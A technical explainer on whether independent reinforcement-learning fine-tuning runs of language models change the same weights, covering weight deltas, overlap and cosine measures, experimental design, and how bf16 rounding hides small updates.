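# Whether reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes the same weights in independent runs, and how to test it

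## What RL fine-tuning changes, and what "the same place" could mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine the model's output. Developers rely on this stage for mathematics, programming and other work that requires long reasoning.

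Different groups often fine-tune the same starting model, each with its own data, settings and random seed. A run's base model is the checkpoint it starts from, even if that checkpoint has already been fine-tuned. Subtracting the base model's weights from the run's final weights gives the weight delta, ΔW. Anyone who has the files can compare the deltas from two independent runs to study whether they changed the model in the same place.

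Published comparisons seem to disagree on whether independent RL runs change the same weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL changed only a minority of the weights, and that runs with different seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same ones, well above chance. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap among five public checkpoints with a common base model and attributed it to a persistent bias that the base model creates. But *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of RL checkpoints layer by layer and found that their weight changes were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. It describes the runs as finding shortcuts at random.

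*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that RL runs in different domains changed overlapping sets of weights, but that the changes within the overlap were only modestly aligned. "The same place" can mean several things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the weights are and how training changes them.

### The matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each block computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back.

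Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, turn the vectors at two positions into a score for how much the later position draws on the earlier one. The value matrix, V, extracts the information to carry over. Q, K and V all take the residual stream as input, as *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) describes, and the output matrix, O, produces the result that the layer adds back to the stream.

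The MLP then works on each token separately. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) describes the gated form common today, in which a gate matrix and an up matrix each expand the token's vector. A nonlinear function of the gate matrix's output scales the up matrix's output, and a down matrix compresses the product to the original width. Together with the attention matrices, this makes seven large matrices per layer. The model also has small normalization weights, an embedding table at the start and an output head at the end.

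When a matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx, the weight in row i and column j determines how much the j-th input number contributes to the i-th output number.

### From rewards to weight changes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives the reward: a calculation is right or wrong, a chess move legal or illegal. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, explains in detail. For each prompt the model samples a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

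advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

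The next step uses the advantages to compute a gradient, a list with one number per weight. For each token in an answer, GRPO computes how fast the token's log-probability would rise if each weight rose slightly. It multiplies these rates by the answer's advantage, which all its tokens share, and averages over tokens and answers to get the gradient; *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely and those of worse-than-average answers less likely. GRPO also stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

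The model can only learn from what it samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce one film quotation, with an all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can get past this obstacle, but with an all-or-nothing reward, what RL can strengthen depends largely on what the base model already produces. This is a reason to expect runs from the same base model to resemble each other. However, sampling could also make them diverge, because two runs with different seeds draw different answers from the first step, take different gradients, and from then on sample from different models.

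Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such loop because its training texts are fixed. It trains the model to give high probability to each token in those texts. Two SFT runs on the same dataset therefore have the same targets, though perhaps in a different order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) sits between the two. It trains on pairs of answers, using a classification loss to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In its usual form the pairs are fixed in advance, so the model samples nothing during training. Whether DPO counts as RL is partly a matter of labelling. Mukherjee and colleagues include it among their seven RL algorithms, so readers interested in RLVR should check which algorithm produced each of their figures. The distinction matters because the loss alone can change a delta's direction. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026)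 reports DPO deltas almost orthogonal to SFT deltas.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the delta and can be combined with any of these losses. It freezes the original matrix and learns ΔW as a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and rank 16, it trains 163,840 numbers instead of about 26 million. The product BA normally fills every entry of the matrix, so nearly all the weights change, and comparing which ones changed does little to distinguish two runs. Because A usually starts random and B starts at zero, the first changes can respond only to input directions spanned by the rows of A. Two LoRA runs with different seeds therefore start in different subspaces, regardless of which directions the task would favour.

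### What the optimizer does to the size of a step

The gradient determines which way each weight moves, and how far it moves depends on the optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so a weight whose gradient is 10,000 times smaller moves 10,000 times less.

Most language-model training uses Adam or its close variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a correction for the first steps, the update is

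step = learning rate × m / √v

Rescaling a weight's gradients multiplies m and √v by the same factor, which cancels in Adam's ratio m/√v. Two weights with steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.000001 therefore both move by roughly one learning rate per step. Kingma and Ba show that the learning rate also approximately bounds the size of a step. Steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing sign, because m averages towards zero while v does not. How far a weight moves under Adam therefore depends more on how consistently its gradients point one way than on how large they are.

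The set of changed weights depends on the optimizer as well as the task. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and found that AdamW left 91.3% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, with similar test scores. The number format also matters, because rounding erases changes too small for the stored precision.

### Directions inside a matrix

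The singular value decomposition (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ, describes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces rather than as individual entries. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a gain σ. It takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs the result along u. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) describes such a triple as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero gain.

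Researchers apply the SVD to the base model's matrix or to ΔW. Qi and colleagues apply it to the base model's matrix, which gives them a shared set of coordinates for expressing every run's delta. The SVD of ΔW shows which input directions the change responds to and which output directions it adds to, in order of importance. The first few directions span a subspace, which is a plane or its counterpart in more dimensions.

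A delta can be sparse without having low rank, and the reverse is also possible. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a delta with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes only 0.1% of the entries but has the full rank of 1,000. A delta with a one in every position changes every entry but has rank one. Full-parameter RL appears to be closer to the first case, since Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that its deltas change few weights but have almost full rank. Rank counts weak and strong directions equally, so a few directions could still account for most of the change.

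### Five senses of "the same place"

With these tools, the claim that two runs changed a model in the same place can mean any of five things.

| Sense | Quantity to compare | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same layers | Each layer's or matrix's share of the total change | Equal shares |
| Same individual weights | The updated sets, i.e. the positions that changed | Identical sets |
| Same subspace | The leading input or output directions of the two deltas | All principal angles 0° |
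| Same direction | The two deltas, each unrolled into one long vector | Cosine of 1 |
| Same effect | The outputs of the two fine-tuned models on chosen inputs | Equal outputs |

The entries run roughly from coarse to fine, though not strictly, and most can be defined in more than one way. A layer's share of the change might mean its share of the changed weights or its share of the summed squares of ΔW, and a layer with a few large changes will rank low on the first and high on the second. Update masks mark each position with a one if it changed and a zero if it did not, so they ignore the size and sign of a change.

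Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one and a line in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only lines at right angles to those already matched. If two planes share only one line, their first principal angle is 0° and their second is larger.

The cosine multiplies the two deltas entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the deltas' lengths. It is 1 for deltas in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal deltas and −1 for opposite ones. Treating a delta as a direction goes back at least to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which named it a task vector and showed that adding and subtracting such vectors adds and removes behaviours.

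Whether two runs have the same effect depends on the inputs. The resulting models may agree on every arithmetic prompt but differ on poetry. It also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Equal benchmark scores are a weak form of sameness, because two models that each solve 70% of a test may solve different problems.

### Two pairs of small matrices

Let two runs change a matrix with three rows and three columns as follows.

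```
ΔW₁ =   1   1   0        ΔW₂ =   1  -1   0
        1   1   0               -1   1   0
        0   0   0                0   0   0
```

Both runs changed the same four weights out of nine, so their sets of updated weights are identical. The products of matching entries are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the cosine similarity between the two deltas is zero. The subspaces also differ. The first delta acts only on the part of an input along (1, 1, 0), and the second acts only on the part along the orthogonal direction (1, −1, 0). For the input (1, 1, 0), the first delta adds (2, 2, 0) to the output and the second adds nothing.

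Now take another pair.

```
ΔW₃ =   1   0   0        ΔW₄ =   0   1   0
        0   1   0                1   0   0
        0   0   0                0   0   0
```

These runs have no changed weight in common, and their cosine is again zero. Yet on the input (1, 1, 0) both deltas add (1, 1, 0), so the two fine-tuned matrices give the same output. On (1, 0, 0) their outputs differ, because one delta adds (1, 0, 0) and the other adds (0, 1, 0). In general, two deltas act alike on an input whenever their difference sends that input to zero, and in a wide matrix this can hold for many inputs. The two deltas also share the same input and output subspace, the plane of the first two coordinates, but they map directions within it differently.

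### What follows from what

Exact agreement in direction is the strongest of the four senses that concern weights. If one delta is a positive multiple of the other, the two runs changed the same weights, in the same subspaces, and divided the change among layers in the same proportions. Their effects may still differ, because a longer step in the same direction can change behaviour further or break it.

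A high cosine below 1 does not guarantee that two runs changed mostly the same weights. Suppose two deltas share a single entry of 10, and each also has 20 entries of 0.1 in positions the other left unchanged. Their cosine is 0.998, but only one in 21 of each run's changed weights is in the other's updated set. This happens because large entries dominate the cosine, while a mask counts every changed weight equally. Adam's fairly uniform steps make such an extreme case unlikely in practice, but the two measures can still differ.

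Knowing how many of the same weights two runs change reveals little about whether their updates point in the same direction. If the runs change disjoint sets of weights, the cosine similarity between their updates is zero, but if they change identical sets, it can take any value between −1 and 1. If all the changes also have the same size, the cosine over identical sets is 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of those weights that both runs change with the same sign. Agreement on 55% of the weights gives a cosine of 0.10, and agreement on 50% gives zero. Runs that change many of the same weights, but in opposite directions about half the time, would be enough to explain the apparent conflict in the literature.

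Two updates can also change the same weights without sharing a subspace, or the reverse, and the two pairs of matrices give an example of each. Updates that share a subspace can still point in different directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports this in real models, where updates from unrelated training texts have leading subspaces that partly overlap but cosines close to zero. Finding that two runs change the same layers doesn't show whether they share weights, subspaces or directions.

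Equal effect differs from the other meanings of "the same place" because it guarantees nothing about the deltas, although identical deltas guarantee equal effect. Ferrando and colleagues give a clear example with two matrices applied one after the other with nothing in between. Rotating the output of the first and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the result unchanged, although nearly every weight may have changed. An attention head has this freedom because V and O affect its output only through their product. The nonlinear function inside the MLP removes this freedom, and Ferrando and colleagues argue that this makes individual MLP neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own.

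### Why the location matters

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, but they have comparatively little evidence about what RL changes in those parts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) criticizes most analyses of RL for grading the model's outputs and leaving open what changed inside. If RL changed the same place in every run, researchers would know where to look in a new model before studying it.

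How useful a recurring change would be depends on what recurs. Recurring layers would narrow the search to part of the network. Recurring weights would give a list of weights to monitor, or to train while freezing the rest. A recurring direction would be the most useful, because it can be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model, and cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. If two runs' weight changes are orthogonal, subtracting one run's change from the other run's model removes none of the other run's change, even if both runs changed exactly the same weights.

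If the location of the change varies by run, results from a single run are hard to interpret. In his chess study, Kshirsagar traced 150 steps of GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model with LoRA and found 86.2% of the change, measured in summed squares, in the MLP matrices, with the gate matrices alone accounting for 56.5%. *PRISM* (2026), which followed RL in two other model families, reports that attention changed most. The measure may explain part of the difference, since a sum of squares favours large matrices and the MLP matrices are usually the largest. The rest could come from the model, the task, LoRA, or chance in a single run. Kshirsagar acknowledges that he had one training run per checkpoint. Without repeat runs from the same base model, we can't tell whether RL consistently concentrates its changes to this model in the gate matrices or did so only in that run.

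## Choosing the runs to compare

Any two RL runs worth comparing have something in common. They may share the base model, the training data and its order, the hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and learning rate), the initial LoRA matrices, or part of their training history. Any of these could make the runs' weight changes similar, so a claim that two runs are independent should come with a list of what they shared.

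Runs with "different seeds" can differ in several ways, because a seed starts a program's random-number generator, and what the generator controls varies between studies. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trained agents to do machine-learning development, the seed set the order of the tasks and the sampling of the answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it set LoRA's matrix A and the order of the data. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the seed also changed which data was used, and two runs on Wikipedia text with different seeds shared only 1% of their training rows.

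Full-parameter RL has no randomly initialized matrix, so a new seed can make two runs differ only by changing the data order and the sampled answers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared seeds 42 and 123, apparently using DPO, since both runs have the same 63.3% sparsity as their DPO run on the same base model. If so, the model generated no answers during training, and the comparison tests only the effect of data order. It doesn't show how much two runs differ when each model is trained on its own answers.

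### One factor at a time

The cleanest design changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| What differs | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun with the same seed) | The highest similarity to expect from this hardware and software |
| Seed | How much chance in ordering and sampling moves the change |
| Data | Whether the training problems affect where the change falls |
| Algorithm | Whether the loss affects it, given the same problems and reward |
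| Reward | Whether it matters which answers the training favours |
| Base model | Whether the same recipe acts alike in another model, at the level of layers or behaviour |

The other comparisons need the seed comparison as a reference. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows why, using the small model SmolLM2-360M fine-tuned on plain text. It compared the 16 leading output directions of pairs of updates on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same subspace). Runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.02 against random subspaces and 0.34 to 0.51 between seeds. With only the random reference, a reader would see several times the overlap expected by chance and conclude that the data hardly matter.

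Changing one factor often changes another. Moving from mathematics to programming changes both the problems and the program that checks the answers, so the comparison between domains in *To Mix or To Merge* varies data and reward together. Datasets of different sizes give different numbers of updates if each run makes one pass through its data. Mukherjee and colleagues made one pass through each of two datasets, and for one of them they had to build the preference pairs by matching correct answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. Their comparison would have isolated the effect of the data better if they had fixed the number of updates and built the pairs the same way for both datasets.

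Mukherjee and colleagues also ran what they call a stress test, changing seed, data and algorithm at once. Such a test is informative mainly if the runs still agree, because if they disagree, you can't tell which change was responsible. Varying one factor at a time avoids this problem but can miss interactions between factors, as they acknowledge. For instance, the data might matter under DPO but not under GRPO. Crossing two datasets with two algorithms, with two seeds for each combination, would take eight runs and give a first look at such interactions.

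The experimenter should also decide beforehand which checkpoint to keep from each run. *MLToolBench* evaluated the final checkpoint, after 100 updates, for every seed and did not select checkpoints by test score. Its three runs rewarded only for the outcome solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of the familiar tasks, so none had failed. A run that collapsed in training might change different weights, and the comparison would then show the effects of the collapse.

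A rerun with the same seed is the simplest control to design, but it is easy to forget. It may not reproduce every weight, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) states that its reruns reproduce the data exactly but not necessarily the trained weights. In RL, a tiny difference can change one sampled token, then the rest of the answer, then the gradient. If two same-seed reruns share 70% of their changed weights, a 65% overlap between runs with different seeds is close to the most one could expect, even though it looks far from complete agreement.

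The rerun should use the same software settings as the main runs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, some settings force deterministic operations, but they can slow training and may not cover every operation. If they make the whole run deterministic, the rerun will match the original exactly. That verifies the code, but it sets the ceiling at 100% and doesn't measure how sensitive training is to small disturbances. Each run should also load a fresh copy of the base model. According to the toolkit's manual, fine-tuning alters a model in place, so repeating a step out of order can start the second run from the first run's final weights.

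### Runs with a shared past

The same problem arises when developers deliberately train a model in stages. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then search, then online customer service, then instruction following. They used RL alone for mathematics and instruction following. For search and customer service, they first used SFT to teach the model the format for calling tools, and then used RL.

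They subtracted the original model's weights from those of the checkpoint at the end of each stage and computed the cosines between the four differences. The cosine between customer service and instruction following was 0.98, which makes their directions look nearly identical. Search had a cosine of about 0.57 with each of these later stages, and mathematics had only about 0.08 with each.

The high value comes from the order of training. The instruction-following model started as the customer-service model, so its total change contains everything that had happened up to that point. If a is the change accumulated so far and b is a new change at right angles to it, the cosine between a and a + b is

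cosine = |a| / √(|a|² + |b|²)

When b is one fifth as long as a, this gives 0.98. Two stages that share no direction can therefore produce almost parallel totals if the second stage's change is much smaller than the first's. Wang and colleagues then isolated the change from RL alone in each of the four domains by subtracting the checkpoint where that RL stage began. The cosines between these changes were all at most 0.004 in absolute value.

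SFT makes the distortion worse. In the same experiments, its updates were typically three to seven times as large as those of RL, so SFT accounts for most of any total that includes both. The same problem arises when two proper RL runs start from one SFT model and someone subtracts the original pretrained model from both. Among the public models that Zhu and colleagues examined, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged between Qwen3-8B-Base and Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, and RL then left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged. Subtracting Qwen3-8B-Base from two RL descendants of that SFT model would make nearly every weight look changed in both, and most of each delta would be the same SFT update. Subtracting the SFT model instead avoids this problem.

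The four stages behind the 0.004 figure differed in data, reward and starting checkpoint, and the comparison includes no stage repeated with a new seed. We therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much would appear between two runs on the same task. The figure doesn't show that RL runs in general are unrelated. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate expert for each domain from the original model, which removes the shared training history. The experts' weights moved in visibly different directions in a two-dimensional projection. Only the mathematics and instruction-following experts were trained with RL alone, so that pair offers the cleanest comparison of RL between domains.

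### Public checkpoints

Training several models with RL is expensive. Mukherjee and colleagues write that they lacked the resources for fully controlled experiments and sometimes used models others had released. Released checkpoints can simply be downloaded, and some come from runs of thousands of steps that few research groups could repeat. But they differ in many ways at once, and not all of the differences are documented. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) uses the released version of OLMo-3 RL-Zero. Its exact optimizer step is undocumented, except that it comes after step 1,900, so researchers cannot match it with another run for length of training.

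Some public checkpoints also descend from others. *Coopshift* (2026) follows seven versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-8B and describes them as successive stages of one lineage, from Qwen3-8B-Base through SFT and RL from human feedback to RL on code and software engineering. Treating the RL versions as separate runs from Qwen3-8B-Base would repeat the error that the 0.98 illustrates.

Two of the five checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues compared, NVIDIA's NV-ProRL and NV-ProRL-v2, may not be independent of each other. All five have DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as their listed base model, and Zhu and colleagues call the runs independent and their data disjoint. But the model card, *Nemotron Research Reasoning Qwen 1.5B* (2025), describes v2 as the result of scaling training from 2,000 to 3,000 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* also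 reports gains for the 3,000-step model over the 2,000-step one. This wording suggests that v2 continued from v1, in which case the two share most of their training.

Neither description names the checkpoint from which v2 started, and one detail suggests that v2 may have been a fresh run rather than a continuation of v1. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that v2 was trained for 3,000 steps with a context of 8,192 tokens, whereas NVIDIA gives v1's context as 16K. Measuring the distances between the checkpoints' weights could help settle the question. Two deltas of similar length at right angles lie about 1.4 times that length apart. If v1 and v2 are much closer together than the other checkpoints are to one another, v2 is probably a continuation. Liu and colleagues did start a later release, BroRL, from a v2 checkpoint, and they raised the number of answers per prompt from 16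 to 512.

The runs also shared training data. Zhu and colleagues list the same mixture for both ProRL models, and the model card names the dataset of DeepScaleR, another of the five, as a training source.

The shared history of the two ProRL models cannot by itself explain the overlap. For the query matrix in the 13th block, Zhu and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.58 over the ten pairs of checkpoints, measured as the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. Random placement would give 0.43. Even if the two ProRL models had changed exactly the same weights and scored 1, the other nine pairs would average (5.8 − 1) / 9, or 0.53, which is still clearly above 0.43. The same calculation leaves an excess in all seven types of matrix. A fair test would nevertheless leave out one of the two models. The shared data are harder to correct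 for, because they may affect several pairs.

### Why the base model has to be the same

A weight's position is meaningful only within one model and its descendants. Each hidden unit of an MLP corresponds to one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix. Reordering the units the same way in all three matrices changes only the order in which the MLP sums their contributions, so its output stays the same. Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the output, as long as the reordering is consistent across Q, K, V and O. Zhu and colleagues use such a reordering to test whether the pretrained weights influence RL's changes.

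In two models pretrained from different random initializations, units with the same function are unlikely to have the same index. If RL changes a unit that is number 12 in one model and its counterpart that is number 3,407 in the other, the update masks won't match. Overlap between deltas from different base models should therefore be low even if RL made the same functional change to both. If the weight matrices also differ in size, they can't be compared position by position.

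The weights of a model and its fine-tuned descendant can be compared one by one, because fine-tuning starts with the units already in place. Researchers can also compare RL on a pretrained model with RL on a further-trained version of it, provided they measure each run's changes from its own starting checkpoint. *PRISM* made this comparison in aggregate and found that RL changed nearly the same proportion of the weights whether it started from the pretrained model or from one with additional "mid-training". In Nemotron-H, the same special parameters stayed frozen in both cases. Performance still differed greatly, and the matching proportions don't show whether RL changed the same individual weights.

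For unrelated base models, one can first try to put the units in a matching order. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this for the masks of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork that can be trained to do as well as the whole. The mask marking that subnetwork doesn't carry over to a network with a different random initialization. Adnan and colleagues suspected that this was only because the units were in a different order, so they permuted the mask to match the new network. In tests on VGG and ResNet image classifiers, networks trained with the permuted mask generalized significantly better than networks trained with the unpermuted one.

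To apply the idea to RL, a researcher would match the units of two base models by their weights or by their responses to the same inputs, reorder one run's delta to fit that matching, and then compute the overlap. The matching must use only the base models. Matching on the deltas would mean searching an enormous number of orderings for one in which the changes coincide, which would produce some overlap even in noise. The researcher could compare the result with the overlap after reordering the delta at random.

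The lottery-ticket result is encouraging but only indirectly relevant, because its masks mark the weights a network keeps rather than the weights training changed. Two language models may also spread the same computation across their units differently, in which case their units can't be matched one to one. It is safer to compare unrelated models by measures that don't depend on how units are numbered, such as each layer's share of the change, or by how the fine-tuned models behave.

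### How many runs

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that much fine-tuning research compares one base model with one post-trained run. It also notes that reproductions of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds supported different conclusions.

A single pair of deltas contains billions of weights, so the overlap between those two runs is known almost exactly, but the overlap with another run can't be predicted as precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found the same problem with test scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions was about 3.4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* computes its intervals by resampling layers and states in its tables that they do not cover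 variation between training runs.

With n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five runs give ten. The pairs are not independent, because each run appears in four of them. Suppose runs A to D overlap by 0.60 with one another, and each overlaps by only 0.50 with run E. The average overlap is 0.56. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.016, which is too small because all four low values come from run E.

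A leave-one-run-out calculation respects this. It removes one run together with all its pairs, averages the remaining six pairs, and repeats this for each run. Here, leaving out E gives 0.60 and leaving out any other run gives 0.55. The standard error follows from the jackknife formula:

standard error = √[ (n − 1)/n × sum of squared deviations of the n averages from their mean ]

The resulting standard error is 0.04, two and a half times the naive figure. With five runs, a 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from roughly 0.45 to 0.67. The interval is only approximate with so few runs, but it includes a random baseline of 0.50, which had seemed well below the average.

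A label permutation test can compare two groups of runs. For example, with four GRPO runs and four DPO runs from the same base model, it can test whether the GRPO runs agree with one another more than the DPO runs do. The test statistic is the average overlap among the GRPO runs minus the average among the DPO runs. The researcher recomputes this difference for all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight runs "GRPO" and the rest "DPO", keeping the overlap between each pair of runs fixed. The p-value is the share of labelings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Since the real labeling is one of the 70, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

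The smallest possible p-value is higher for the more important question here, whether runs with the same algorithm agree more than runs with different algorithms. The statistic for this question is the average overlap within groups minus the average overlap between them. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change it, so every value occurs at least twice among the 70 ways to split eight runs into two named groups of four, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/70, or about 0.029. With three runs per group there are only 20 assignments, so the minimum is 0.10. This kind of test therefore needs at least four runs in each group to reach the usual 5% level, however many weights the model has.

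## Deciding which weights count as changed

To compare which weights two runs updated, a researcher must first decide which weights each run changed. Subtracting the base model's weights from the final ones can miss changes, because most released checkpoints store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to record many of the small changes RL makes. Studies also differ in how large a difference must be to count as a change. In figures from Mukherjee and colleagues, one checkpoint has 96% of its weights unchanged under one tolerance and 72% under another.

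### What bf16 can record

A bf16 number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent places the number between two consecutive powers of two, and the mantissa picks one of 128 evenly spaced values in that interval. If the size of a weight lies between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the distance from one value to the next is

spacing = 2ᵉ⁻⁷

Large weights are therefore stored on a coarser grid than small ones. A value between two grid points rounds to the nearer one, so a stored weight changes only after the underlying value has moved about half the grid spacing.

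A common learning rate for RL is 10⁻⁶, and under Adam a weight with a steady gradient moves by about that much per step. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where the spacing between representable values is 2⁻¹³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Its stored value changes after it moves about half that distance, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 61 steps in one direction. A weight of 0.0005 lies between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻¹⁰, where the spacing is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, so two steps are enough.

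The same arithmetic may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no changes in the normalization weights, which are often around 1. Representable values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so a weight in that range needs about 3,900 steps in one direction to change, more than most RL runs take.

### Dense gradients, sparse changes

If a trainer kept its weights only in bf16, a weight of 0.02 would never change at this learning rate, because it would round back to its starting value after every step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports updates being lost in this way in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

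Mixed-precision training avoids losing small updates to rounding by keeping a 32-bit master copy of every weight. At each step the trainer rounds the master copy to bf16, computes the gradient with the rounded weights, and applies Adam's step to the master copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 10⁻⁶ changes the master weight and later steps add to it. The rounded weight moves to the next bf16 value when the master weight crosses the midpoint between that value and the current one.

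A weight of 0.02 that moves steadily by 10⁻⁶ per step crosses a midpoint between adjacent bf16 values every 122 steps. Its bf16 value is therefore the same before and after more than 99% of steps, but differs between the start and end of a 400-step run.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in real runs. They wanted to send less data from the machine that trains a model to the machines that generate its answers, which need the new weights as training proceeds. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on mathematics with GRPO, using four seeds and 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value. Their method, PULSE, sends only the values that changed. With 7-billion-parameter models,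 it cut the average upload from 14 GB to 108 MB, and the receiving machines still reconstructed the trainer's bf16 weights exactly.

They explain the effect by comparing Adam's step with the size of the weight. They prove that

step ≤ learning rate × √[(1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂)]

where β₁ and β₂ are the fractions of the running averages m and v that Adam carries over to the next step. With their settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is ten learning rates. Their learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, so even the largest possible step, 3 × 10⁻⁵, is about half of what a weight of 0.02 needs. Steps approach the limit only when large gradients suddenly follow a long period of tiny ones, because m reacts faster than v.

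An Adam step is usually about one learning rate in size. A single step of that size, starting from the middle of a rounding interval, changes the stored value only for weights smaller than about 256 learning rates, which is 0.00077 here. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were larger than that. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, partly because Adam's steps shrink when gradients keep changing sign. The start of training supports this explanation. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights fell to its lowest point, about 98%, just as the rate reached its full value.

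Miahi and Belilovsky list bf16 as the precision of these runs, so small updates may not have been able to accumulate. However, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights stayed the same at each step.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, also measured changes in the master copy while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five RL settings. Each step changed at least 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but no more than 0.7% of the bf16 weights. For the GRPO run, they also give the count in two other formats.

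| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (10 mantissa bits) | 2.43% |
| bf16 (7 mantissa bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits in all) | 0.07% |

The optimizer made the same updates in every row, and only the rounding differs.

Multiplying a per-step figure by the number of steps overestimates the change over a run, because many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth step of the GRPO run, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked a longer run that used PRIME, an RL algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. About 20% of the weights ended up changed, another 8% changed along the way but returned to their starting values, and 72% never changed. They describe this last group as untouched, but if gradients were as dense as in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, most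 of these weights probably did move, by too little to change the stored values.

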